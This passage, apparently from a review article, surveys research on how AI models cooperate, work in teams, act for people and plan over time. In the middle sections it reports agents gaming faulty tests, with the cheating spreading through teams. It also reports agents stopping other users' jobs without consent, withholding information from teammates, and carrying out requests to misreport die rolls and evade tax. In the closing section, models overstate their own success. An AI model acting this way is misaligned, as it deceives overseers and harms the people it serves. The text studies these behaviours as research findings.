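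Gemini's pattern can be the best play for a selfish agent whose partner may be willing to reciprocate, as the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982. The agent builds trust while it is useful, then exploits it. Backward induction doesn't quite predict this pattern, because it rules out cooperation from the start. A model can show the pattern without reasoning training. Cooperation by the conversational model GPT-4.1 dropped from 47 per cent in the ninth round to 1.5 per cent in the tenth.

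Three newer models also differed in the last round. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reported on 20-round games against scripted partners. When the partner rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it had read beforehand that the partner had a cooperative reputation, but not always if the reputation was bad. The three models differed much less over the whole game, cooperating 52 to 57 per cent of the time. Three older conversational models had cooperated 43 to 57 per cent of the time, so the newer models were not generally less cooperative.

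Affonso suggests that the recent Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may not be applying backward induction to these choices. If they value cooperation, better reasoning need not change their behaviour, but if they have overlooked the significance of the last round, they might start defecting once they notice it. In either case, a selfish partner that knew it was playing Claude could cooperate until the last round and then defect without risking retaliation.

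### Selfish goals and poor judgement

Low cooperation is not in itself a bias, and high cooperation does not show that a model is free of bias. Suppose an agent values each of its partner's points at w times one of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, played once, its options are worth:

- if the partner cooperates, 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting
- if the partner defects, 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting

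Whatever the agent expects its partner to do, it should cooperate if w is above 2/3 and defect if w is below 1/4. Both kinds of agent maximise expected utility and differ only in their goals. A model may have acquired a high w from training that rewards considerate answers, or act as if w were zero because it treats the game as a problem with a textbook solution. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the models what to aim for, so the results could reflect different assumptions about the goal.

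Over several rounds, however, constant defection can be a mistake even for a selfish player. In the earlier ten-round example with a partner that copies the last move, constant defection earned 14 points out of a possible 32, while constant cooperation would have earned 30. Claude's last-round cooperation would therefore leave it 2 points short of the maximum against such a partner, and GPT-5 Nano's constant defection would leave it 18 short. GPT-5 Nano may have predicted that every partner would defect. If so, it had little chance of seeing evidence to the contrary, because its first defection would make a copying partner defect from the second round on.

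Researchers who don't know a player's goals can identify a choice as an error if it makes little sense under any likely goal. De Melo and colleagues used the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does and is also best for the pair. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. One explanation GPT-4o generated was that defecting again was safer because the partner had a competitive reputation, although defecting could only lower GPT-4o's own score. The newer reasoning models cooperated every time, so on this test they both cooperated more and judged better. They still did better than the older models when the researchers reduced the amount of thinking, so some of the improvement probably came from training. The two generations also differ in much besides reasoning.

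*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between selfishness and error in one now outdated model, GPT-4. In a prisoner's dilemma, one scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. Because the partner cooperated regardless, defecting earned GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8, so what looks like an irrational grudge raised its score. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the partner would play, it defected in every round, which earned the most points.

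GPT-4 did worse in a game called the battle of the sexes. Two players each choose football or ballet, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. People often solve this by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 chose its favourite every time. They matched in half of the ten rounds, so GPT-4 scored 50 points and its partner scored 35. Taking turns would have given each of them 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points.

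Selfishness can't explain a choice that loses the player 35 points. Strong spite could explain it, because GPT-4 finished 15 points ahead of its partner instead of level, but a further test makes that unlikely. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, but it did not use this knowledge when choosing. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, it began taking turns. The same instruction improved coordination in games with 195 people and raised the people's scores. In this case, extra reasoning helped both sides because their interests overlapped and the model had not been using a prediction it could already make.

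Models can also fail to cooperate when they are instructed to benefit the group. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of a model, each told to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent needed information held by the others to complete its tasks, and the sender lost nothing by sharing it. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the possible output, compared with 50 per cent for the weaker o3-mini and 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To find out why, the researchers automated either the requests for information or the replies. When replies were automatic, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could do the tasks. When requests were automatic and o3 decided whether to reply, it reached 15 per cent.

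Withholding information gained o3 nothing and went against its instructions. The agents' written reasoning suggests that much of the withholding was deliberate, although such reasoning may not show what determined a choice. The models may have treated the task as a contest. That would resemble the fixed-pie bias if they believed that helping a colleague meant falling behind, or spite if they wanted to win. A small payment for sharing improved results for models that withheld. More capable models did not generally do better or worse, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

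### When the shared goal is not worth reaching

Most of these experiments count cooperation as the good outcome, so they can miss a model that cooperates when it should not. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this with a collective-risk dilemma, a game designed to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Contributions are not returned in either case.

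If every player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half. The group does better on average by paying nothing when the risk is lower, and by paying exactly 120 when it is higher. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half of the groups reached the target at a 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent.

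The researchers ran groups of six copies of a model at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty. They chose five models of the kind that companies might use in large numbers. Four of them paid close to an equal share at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 paid much more. The table shows the average payment at zero risk, first under the original prompt and then when the prompt said that only the player's own final payoff mattered. It also shows the average payoff over all risk levels under the original prompt. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

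| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk, goal stated | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 5.0 |

A very cautious player might pay 20 units to remove a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, but neither caution nor generosity explains paying when there is no risk, because the money helps nobody. The original prompt used the word "must" about the group reaching the target and didn't give players a goal, so the models may have taken reaching the target as their task. Replacing the loaded wording with neutral terms made little difference, but stating the player's goal nearly eliminated the payments from Claude and Gemini. Much of the apparent cooperation at zero risk therefore probably came from a misunderstanding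 about the goal.

Stating the goal did not make most models adapt to the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units at both 10 and 90 per cent risk, and only GPT-5.6 Luna changed substantially, from 7.7 units to 20.1. Yet when asked in separate calls which strategy earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk. Like GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes, they could give the right answer but did not act on it. The results don't show how the best reasoning models would play, because the versions of Qwen and Grok in the study did not use extended reasoning and none of the five models was its developer's strongest.

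Counting how often groups reached the target would have hidden the worst errors. Groups of Gemini and groups of Grok reached it in every game, but Grok's agents kept paying after the pool was full and ended with a quarter as much as Gemini's. Qwen made the opposite mistake, typically paying 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Skipping the last payment could lose a player nearly everything, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma defecting in the last round is the selfish player's best move. When the other five players were scripted to pay 2 units every round, Qwen's final payment would have brought the pool to exactly the target of 120. At a 90 per cent risk, paying would have guaranteed Qwen 20 units, while not paying left it with a 10 per cent chance of keeping 22, worth 2.2 on average.

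One such player can make a group fail when the others leave no margin for error. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their share. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents could make up the shortfall because they tended to contribute slightly more than their share.

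## What happens when AI agents work in groups or act for people

Simple games give some indication of how well a model works in a team. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six cooperation games. Teams of each model then analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that made more effort in a joint-effort game tended to write more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. But the players in such a game all face the same choice, whereas members of a real team divide up the work, copy from one another and often answer to different people. Human groups fail in well-known ways when they do these things.

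### Nobody's job to check

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, because each person feels less obliged to act when someone else could.

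Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same failure in teams of Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

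Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. The more capable models had larger gaps on this task, but that pattern did not hold on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

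To find the cause, the researchers had another model check the agents' transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do each of these things less often than single agents. On average, some agent noticed the harm in only 27 per cent of team runs. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. In the news task it shrank only from 12 points to 10, so diffusion of responsibility explains much less there. The cause may also differ from the human one, because a coder that leaves the rest of the program alone may be obeying an instruction to write its own part.

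Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat and telling every coder that safety was its personal responsibility. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. First-aid instructors similarly tell people to point at one bystander and ask that person to call an ambulance. The specification on its own did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious.

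### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a team can also learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

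OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect was smaller in other models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

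These rates look high beside the classic evidence on people. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, and about a quarter of them never did. But Asch's participants gained nothing by conforming, whereas the agents could pass their test only by cheating. A field experiment by Kees Keizer and colleagues (2008) is a closer match because it tested rule-breaking. They hung flyers on bicycles parked beside a wall with a sign forbidding graffiti. 33 per cent of cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground when the wall was clean, and 69 per cent did when it had graffiti. People and models both break rules more readily when they see that others have, but the tasks differ too much to say which are more suggestible.

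An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid found signs of both. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Some of the cheating had no social cause, since a third of team agents cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

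Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Early warnings reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one honest agent's warning and 2 after two warnings. Asch likewise found that people conformed about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

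### Whether a good example lasts

If bad examples spread among AI agents, good ones might too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this in a ten-player public goods game. They used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and replaced none, one or two players with programs that always gave everything. Without such a program, contributions started around 55 per cent of each player's wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round, much as they fall among people. One generous program stopped the decline, and two produced a slight rise. Showing players each other's contributions helped about as much as one generous program.

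Each model then played a single round with nine strangers. Models that had played alongside generous programs generally gave no more than the others. GPT-4.1 did give more, but only if it had played with two such programs and all contributions had been visible. The researchers conclude that the models complied with a norm without adopting it.

The test was hard to pass because the models took only a short summary of their beliefs into the new game. Vaid's experiments suggest that how much agents carry over matters. Agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. A model's training does not change while it works, so what it learns from other agents lasts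 only as long as the text it carries forward. Frequently restarting agents might therefore limit the spread of cheating, but it would also erase good habits.

### One agent for each person

The teams described so far shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four developers each wanted to merge a correction into the same software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The study compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could message one another. The table shows results for the first two settings as a percentage of the best possible outcome, and for the clinic, how often the urgent patient got an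 appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 30 | 32 / 12 |
| Software release | 92 / 81 | 93 / 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 / 71 | 74 / 65 |

In a fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one person had a particular request. The single agent met that request about twice as often as the teams did.

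The single agent differs from the team in two ways, since it serves everybody and has all the information in one place. Missing information was only part of why teams did worse. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had every relevant fact in 80 per cent of the urgent cases that the team failed. With the computing budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Again, this looks like diffusion of responsibility, and naming a leader helped. Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they had a lead agent that ranked jobs by value.

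A leader made almost no difference to the food orders and bookings, where the problem was that agents acted before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had read it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. When the researchers reran failed orders, Opus 5 teams met the request in 46 per cent of unchanged reruns and in 73 per cent of reruns where the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

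A group can also score well overall when agents treat individuals badly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

### The people who give the instructions

When each person has an agent, differences between people can carry over through the instructions they give. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated as buyers and sellers. The agents' deals varied at least as much as deals between people, so using AI did not make the outcomes more uniform. Who wrote the instructions affected the deals as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped predict the results, although the agents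 were not told either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in human negotiations, so the agents were not simply imitating the writers.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found a related pattern on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X, and the agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Personality and style are not biases, however, and neither study shows that a specific error such as the fixed-pie assumption passes from owner to agent. Such an error could easily pass through instructions, because a negotiator who believes the other side must lose can write that belief into them. Even a perfectly rational agent might then carry out a mistaken plan.

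People may also ask an agent to do what they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported ten rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote exact rules for a machine to follow and about 50 per cent when they chose the examples that trained it. Only about 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from a lie without spelling it out.

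These percentages are not quite comparable, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls, so the scoring does not account for them.

When people gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task they requested no more cheating from machines than from human agents. Across this task and another about tax evasion, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for outright cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit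 ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own instructions.

### When delegation helps a group

Groups have also cooperated more when people delegated to programs. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with the six-player collective-risk game, in which groups that missed a target faced a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person picked one of five simple programs to play instead, 13 of 15 did, and when people adjusted a program's settings, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices, because people who might have stopped paying when they saw others hold back couldn't change their program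 during the game.

A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found a drawback to delegating. It tested 115 groups of four with a 50 per cent risk. People who delegated contributed in more rounds than those who played for themselves. But when players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, groups that played in person reached the target 91 per cent of the time, and groups that delegated did so significantly less often. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, the two kinds of group did about equally well, though groups that delegated paid 92 units on average in their first game, when 80 would have been enough. Setting the program in advance keeps people from giving in to temptation during the game, but it also keeps them from correcting the program halfway through.

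Delegation could still hurt cooperation if people resented dealing with someone else's AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found no sign that the choice to delegate had this effect, since people treated a language model about equally well whether the other person had chosen to let it decide or it had been randomly assigned to do so.

The die-roll and collective-risk experiments gave opposite results partly because they reward different things. Lying about a die roll earns more money whatever anyone else does, so there is no one to reassure with a promise made in advance. In the collective-risk game with a 90 per cent risk, a player whose partners contribute exactly their share also does best by contributing. The main danger is that players lose faith in one another partway through, which a fixed program prevents. Players in this game also had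 to choose how their program would contribute, so they couldn't leave the selfish choice to the machine, as people could with the dial in the die-roll experiment. But a fixed program still serves whatever aim its owner has, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite negotiation and trading experiments in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person.

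## Whether models choose and plan for the long term

Cooperation often means giving something up now for a later benefit, so it depends partly on patience. An agent can neglect the future because it puts little value on later rewards, because it abandons a patient plan when an early reward comes near, or because it carries out long plans badly. Each failing needs its own test, since a model that would wait ten years for a larger payment may still be unable to manage a ten-day project.

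### How models value later rewards

Early models looked much less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between 1,000 tokens in a month's time and a larger number one month to three years after that. The larger number grew with the delay, at an annual interest rate of 5 to 200 per cent. Across 22 languages, GPT-3.5 chose to wait 22 per cent of the time and GPT-4 16 per cent. GPT-3.5 waited about as often at 5 per cent interest as at 200, so its answers barely depended on how much it stood to gain. For GPT-4, the researchers estimated the annual discount rate δ (delta) that best explained its choices, where a reward of r due in d months is worth

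r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

GPT-4's annual discount rate was about 170 to 220 per cent, depending on the group of languages. At 200 per cent, a token due in a year is worth a third of a token today. Comparable studies of people had all found rates below 100 per cent. GPT-4's rate fell to between 120 and 150 per cent when it explained its reasoning before choosing.

On a standard questionnaire, later models look more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one later. The answers are used to calculate a discount rate k, where a sum A due in D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today. People in an earlier study averaged 0.013, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025, and Claude and Gemini models scored 0.0016. This means $100 due in 30 days is worth about $72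 today at the human rate and about $95 at the Claude and Gemini rate.

Further tests cast doubt on the Qwen models' apparent patience. When the researchers varied the later sum to find the point at which the model's answer changed, Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, above the human average. When the model reasoned before answering, it kept choosing the immediate sum on 17 of the 27 questions, even when the later sum was 20 times as large. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that it might need the money immediately. The larger Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, made the opposite mistake and chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that most of the models it covers, including several reasoning versions, did not follow the expected pattern of waiting more often when the premium was larger or the delay shorter.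 A single discount rate can therefore be a poor description of what a model will choose.

Instructions can also change how patient a model appears. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 down the list. Each model picked the first choice at which it would wait. Switching at 19 cents implies a discount factor of 0.95 for the extra three weeks. The researchers told each model to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others, and measured the difference between the two average discount factors. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to it. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to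 be future-oriented.

The two reasoning models also gave patient answers when told simply to act as an AI. But a large difference between prompts mainly shows that a model follows instructions. And the list has no amount between 19 and 20 cents, so we can't tell a fairly patient model from an extremely patient one by its answers. Mazyaki and colleagues describe a comparison with human decision-makers but report no human figures, so their results don't show whether the models were more patient than people.

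### Whether the preference reverses

All of these studies measure impatience. Present bias also requires a switch to the earlier reward as it comes near, so researchers can detect it only by offering the same two rewards from a distance and again when the first is due. Goli and Singh set the earlier reward a month away to keep present bias out of their results, and Mazyaki and colleagues set it a week away. The questionnaire used by Rios-Sialer and colleagues offers money today but never repeats a choice with both dates pushed back, so what they call present bias is impatience.

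Studies of how the discount rate changes with delay come closer to a test. *Utility Engineering* found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, as it often does people's, and fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

Such a curve leads to reversals only if the chooser reapplies it at each date, counting delays from that date. A model with no record of its earlier plan could easily do this, because it would count delays from the day of each new request. But fitting a curve to one set of answers doesn't show that the model would do so.

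*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports a conflicting result. Its models discounted at a constant rate, which would not cause them to reverse their plans. They still shared some human quirks, such as showing more patience when the sums were larger. They lacked another well-documented one, so they were probably not just repeating published findings. The researchers suggest that the wording itself influences the choice, since the models represent large sums as closer in meaning to words about delay and the future. If so, a discount rate measured with $20 may not apply to $20,000. Only a test that repeats the choice as the date approaches would show whether models reverse their plans.

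### Changing a model's patience from the inside

Researchers have also looked for time preference in the numbers a model computes as it reads and answers. These computations pass through a series of layers, each of which modifies the result of the one before. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied a version of Qwen3-4B in four steps:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they concerned the near or the distant future.
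2. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2 per cent of the time.
3. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices and copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second. If the choice changed, that component had helped to cause it. The most influential components lay between layers 17 and 35.
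4. They added a fixed pattern of activity, pointing from short-term towards long-term answers, while the model ran. At layer 22 this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer, relative to a short-term one, by about 3.4.

Pushing harder made the model's writing worse. The same layers also carried information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, so they are not specific to patience.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used the last of these steps on the larger Qwen3-32B and measured its effect on the model's advice. Their steering direction was the difference between the model's average internal activity over 400 long-term answers and over 400 short-term ones. The model then advised a user choosing between one sum now and another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. Without steering, it recommended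 waiting once the later sum was about 2.7 times the earlier one, on average across the delays. Strong steering towards the short term raised this to 8.3 times, and equally strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. Steering of the same strength in a random direction had smaller and inconsistent effects.

A moderate push towards the long term also made the model's travel plans pass more common-sense checks, but a very strong push made the plans worse. However, the direction may represent more than time. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive, and pushing a model towards that style might improve its trip planning without making it value the future more.

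Changing a model's attitude to risk can also change its patience. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, confirmed that several models avoided risk and discounted later rewards. They then used prompts that drew out cautious and daring answers to find a direction for risk inside each model, and pushed the models along it. A push towards taking risks lowered the discount rate, making the models more patient, and a push towards caution raised it. Among people, by contrast, those who avoid risk tend to be more patient. If the effect found in these models holds for agents in use, a developer who makes an agent more cautious might accidentally make it more short-sighted.

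### An answer with nothing at stake

A model that answers a survey never waits for the money and could not spend it, so its answer may be a prediction of what people would choose. The explanations that Mazyaki and colleagues collected are consistent with this. A DeepSeek model gave two different answers to the same list, switching at 14 cents one time and at 16 cents the other. When questioned, it wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated what a typical person would do. Models can be wrong about why they made a choice, but this explanation is plausible because descriptions of human impatience are common in the text they learn from.

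Despite this objection, the surveys are still useful, because a model that copies human impatience when it advises someone about a pension can do harm, whether or not it has preferences of its own. But survey answers are poor evidence of how an agent will behave when delay affects its work. *Why wait?* (2026) argues that researchers should derive discount rates from an agent's circumstances, including how its rewards and assets might grow while it waits, instead of treating impatience as a fixed trait. Unlike an animal that may die before its food arrives, a model filling in a questionnaire has no such reason to hurry.

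A test can make delay matter by having the model choose for someone else. In *EconEvals* (2025), the model chooses for a user between $100 today and a larger sum one month to five years later. Some versions state the annual interest rate the user wants applied, so there is a correct answer. At 10 per cent, compounded continuously, $100 today is worth as much as $110.52 in a year, so the model should wait for $112 but not for $109. These versions test whether an agent can carry out its user's time preference, which matters more to most users than the agent's own.

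Bargaining experiments can reduce the payoff with each round of delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives buyer and seller agents discount factors in their prompts. With a factor of 0.9, a deal worth 100 in the first round is worth only 81 in the third. The paper distinguishes this assigned patience from how much delay actually harms the firm an agent represents. A round between two agents takes seconds, but waiting for human approval may take days. A firm could therefore make its agent more patient than the firm itself is.

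In a third design, the model must repeatedly choose whether to keep waiting. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the experiments in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. It divides the wait into simulated minutes, so researchers can see when a model stops waiting. This is closer to the human problem than asking a single question, although the model still feels no hunger. Delay harms an agent more directly when it uses up something the agent needs for its task, such as its computing budget or the time left before a deadline.

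A short-sighted choice can have causes other than impatience, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates several of them. Suppose an agent can take 5 points now, or take 3 now and 4 more on the next turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option is worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, so a patient agent should choose it. An impatient agent with a factor of 0.4 values it at only 4.6 and takes the 5. But an agent that looks only one step ahead also takes the 5, because it never considers the 4, and an erratic agent will sometimes take the 5 by mistake. Making the agent value the future more would help only if the cause was impatience.

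### Forecasting their own work

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, but the newest AI agents tend to overestimate. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, and its actual time was measured in a separate run with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents.

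| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median time taken | Ended within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 13 minutes | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 10 minutes | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 6 minutes | 39% |

One possible reason for the high forecasts is that most of what models have read about how long tasks take describes people. The agents seem to allow for some of the difference. In a preliminary test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that a skilled professional would need three to four times as long as the models themselves would. This allowance may be too small, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

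Keeping to a requested time is a different skill from forecasting. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only about twice as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with usable records, it appeared to finish and then wait until the time was up. In 74 others, it rechecked earlier work. Each of the three agents scored better with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

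An agent that finishes sooner than it forecast may have stopped before completing the task. On one computer task, Fable stopped with a score of 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes, but reached 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour. The planning fallacy in people concerns how long it takes to finish a task properly, whereas an agent can stop whenever it judges the work complete. So whether its time estimates are too optimistic also depends on how well it judges whether it has succeeded.

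AI agents have been poor at judging their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked fresh copies of each model to review the results and estimate the chance that each attempt had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's copies gave an average estimate of 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the attempts had succeeded. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Copies that saw only the task and the existing code, before any work began, were also overconfident, and Gemini's estimates averaged 99 per cent. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. All three models now have successors, which may judge their work better.

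### Failing projects

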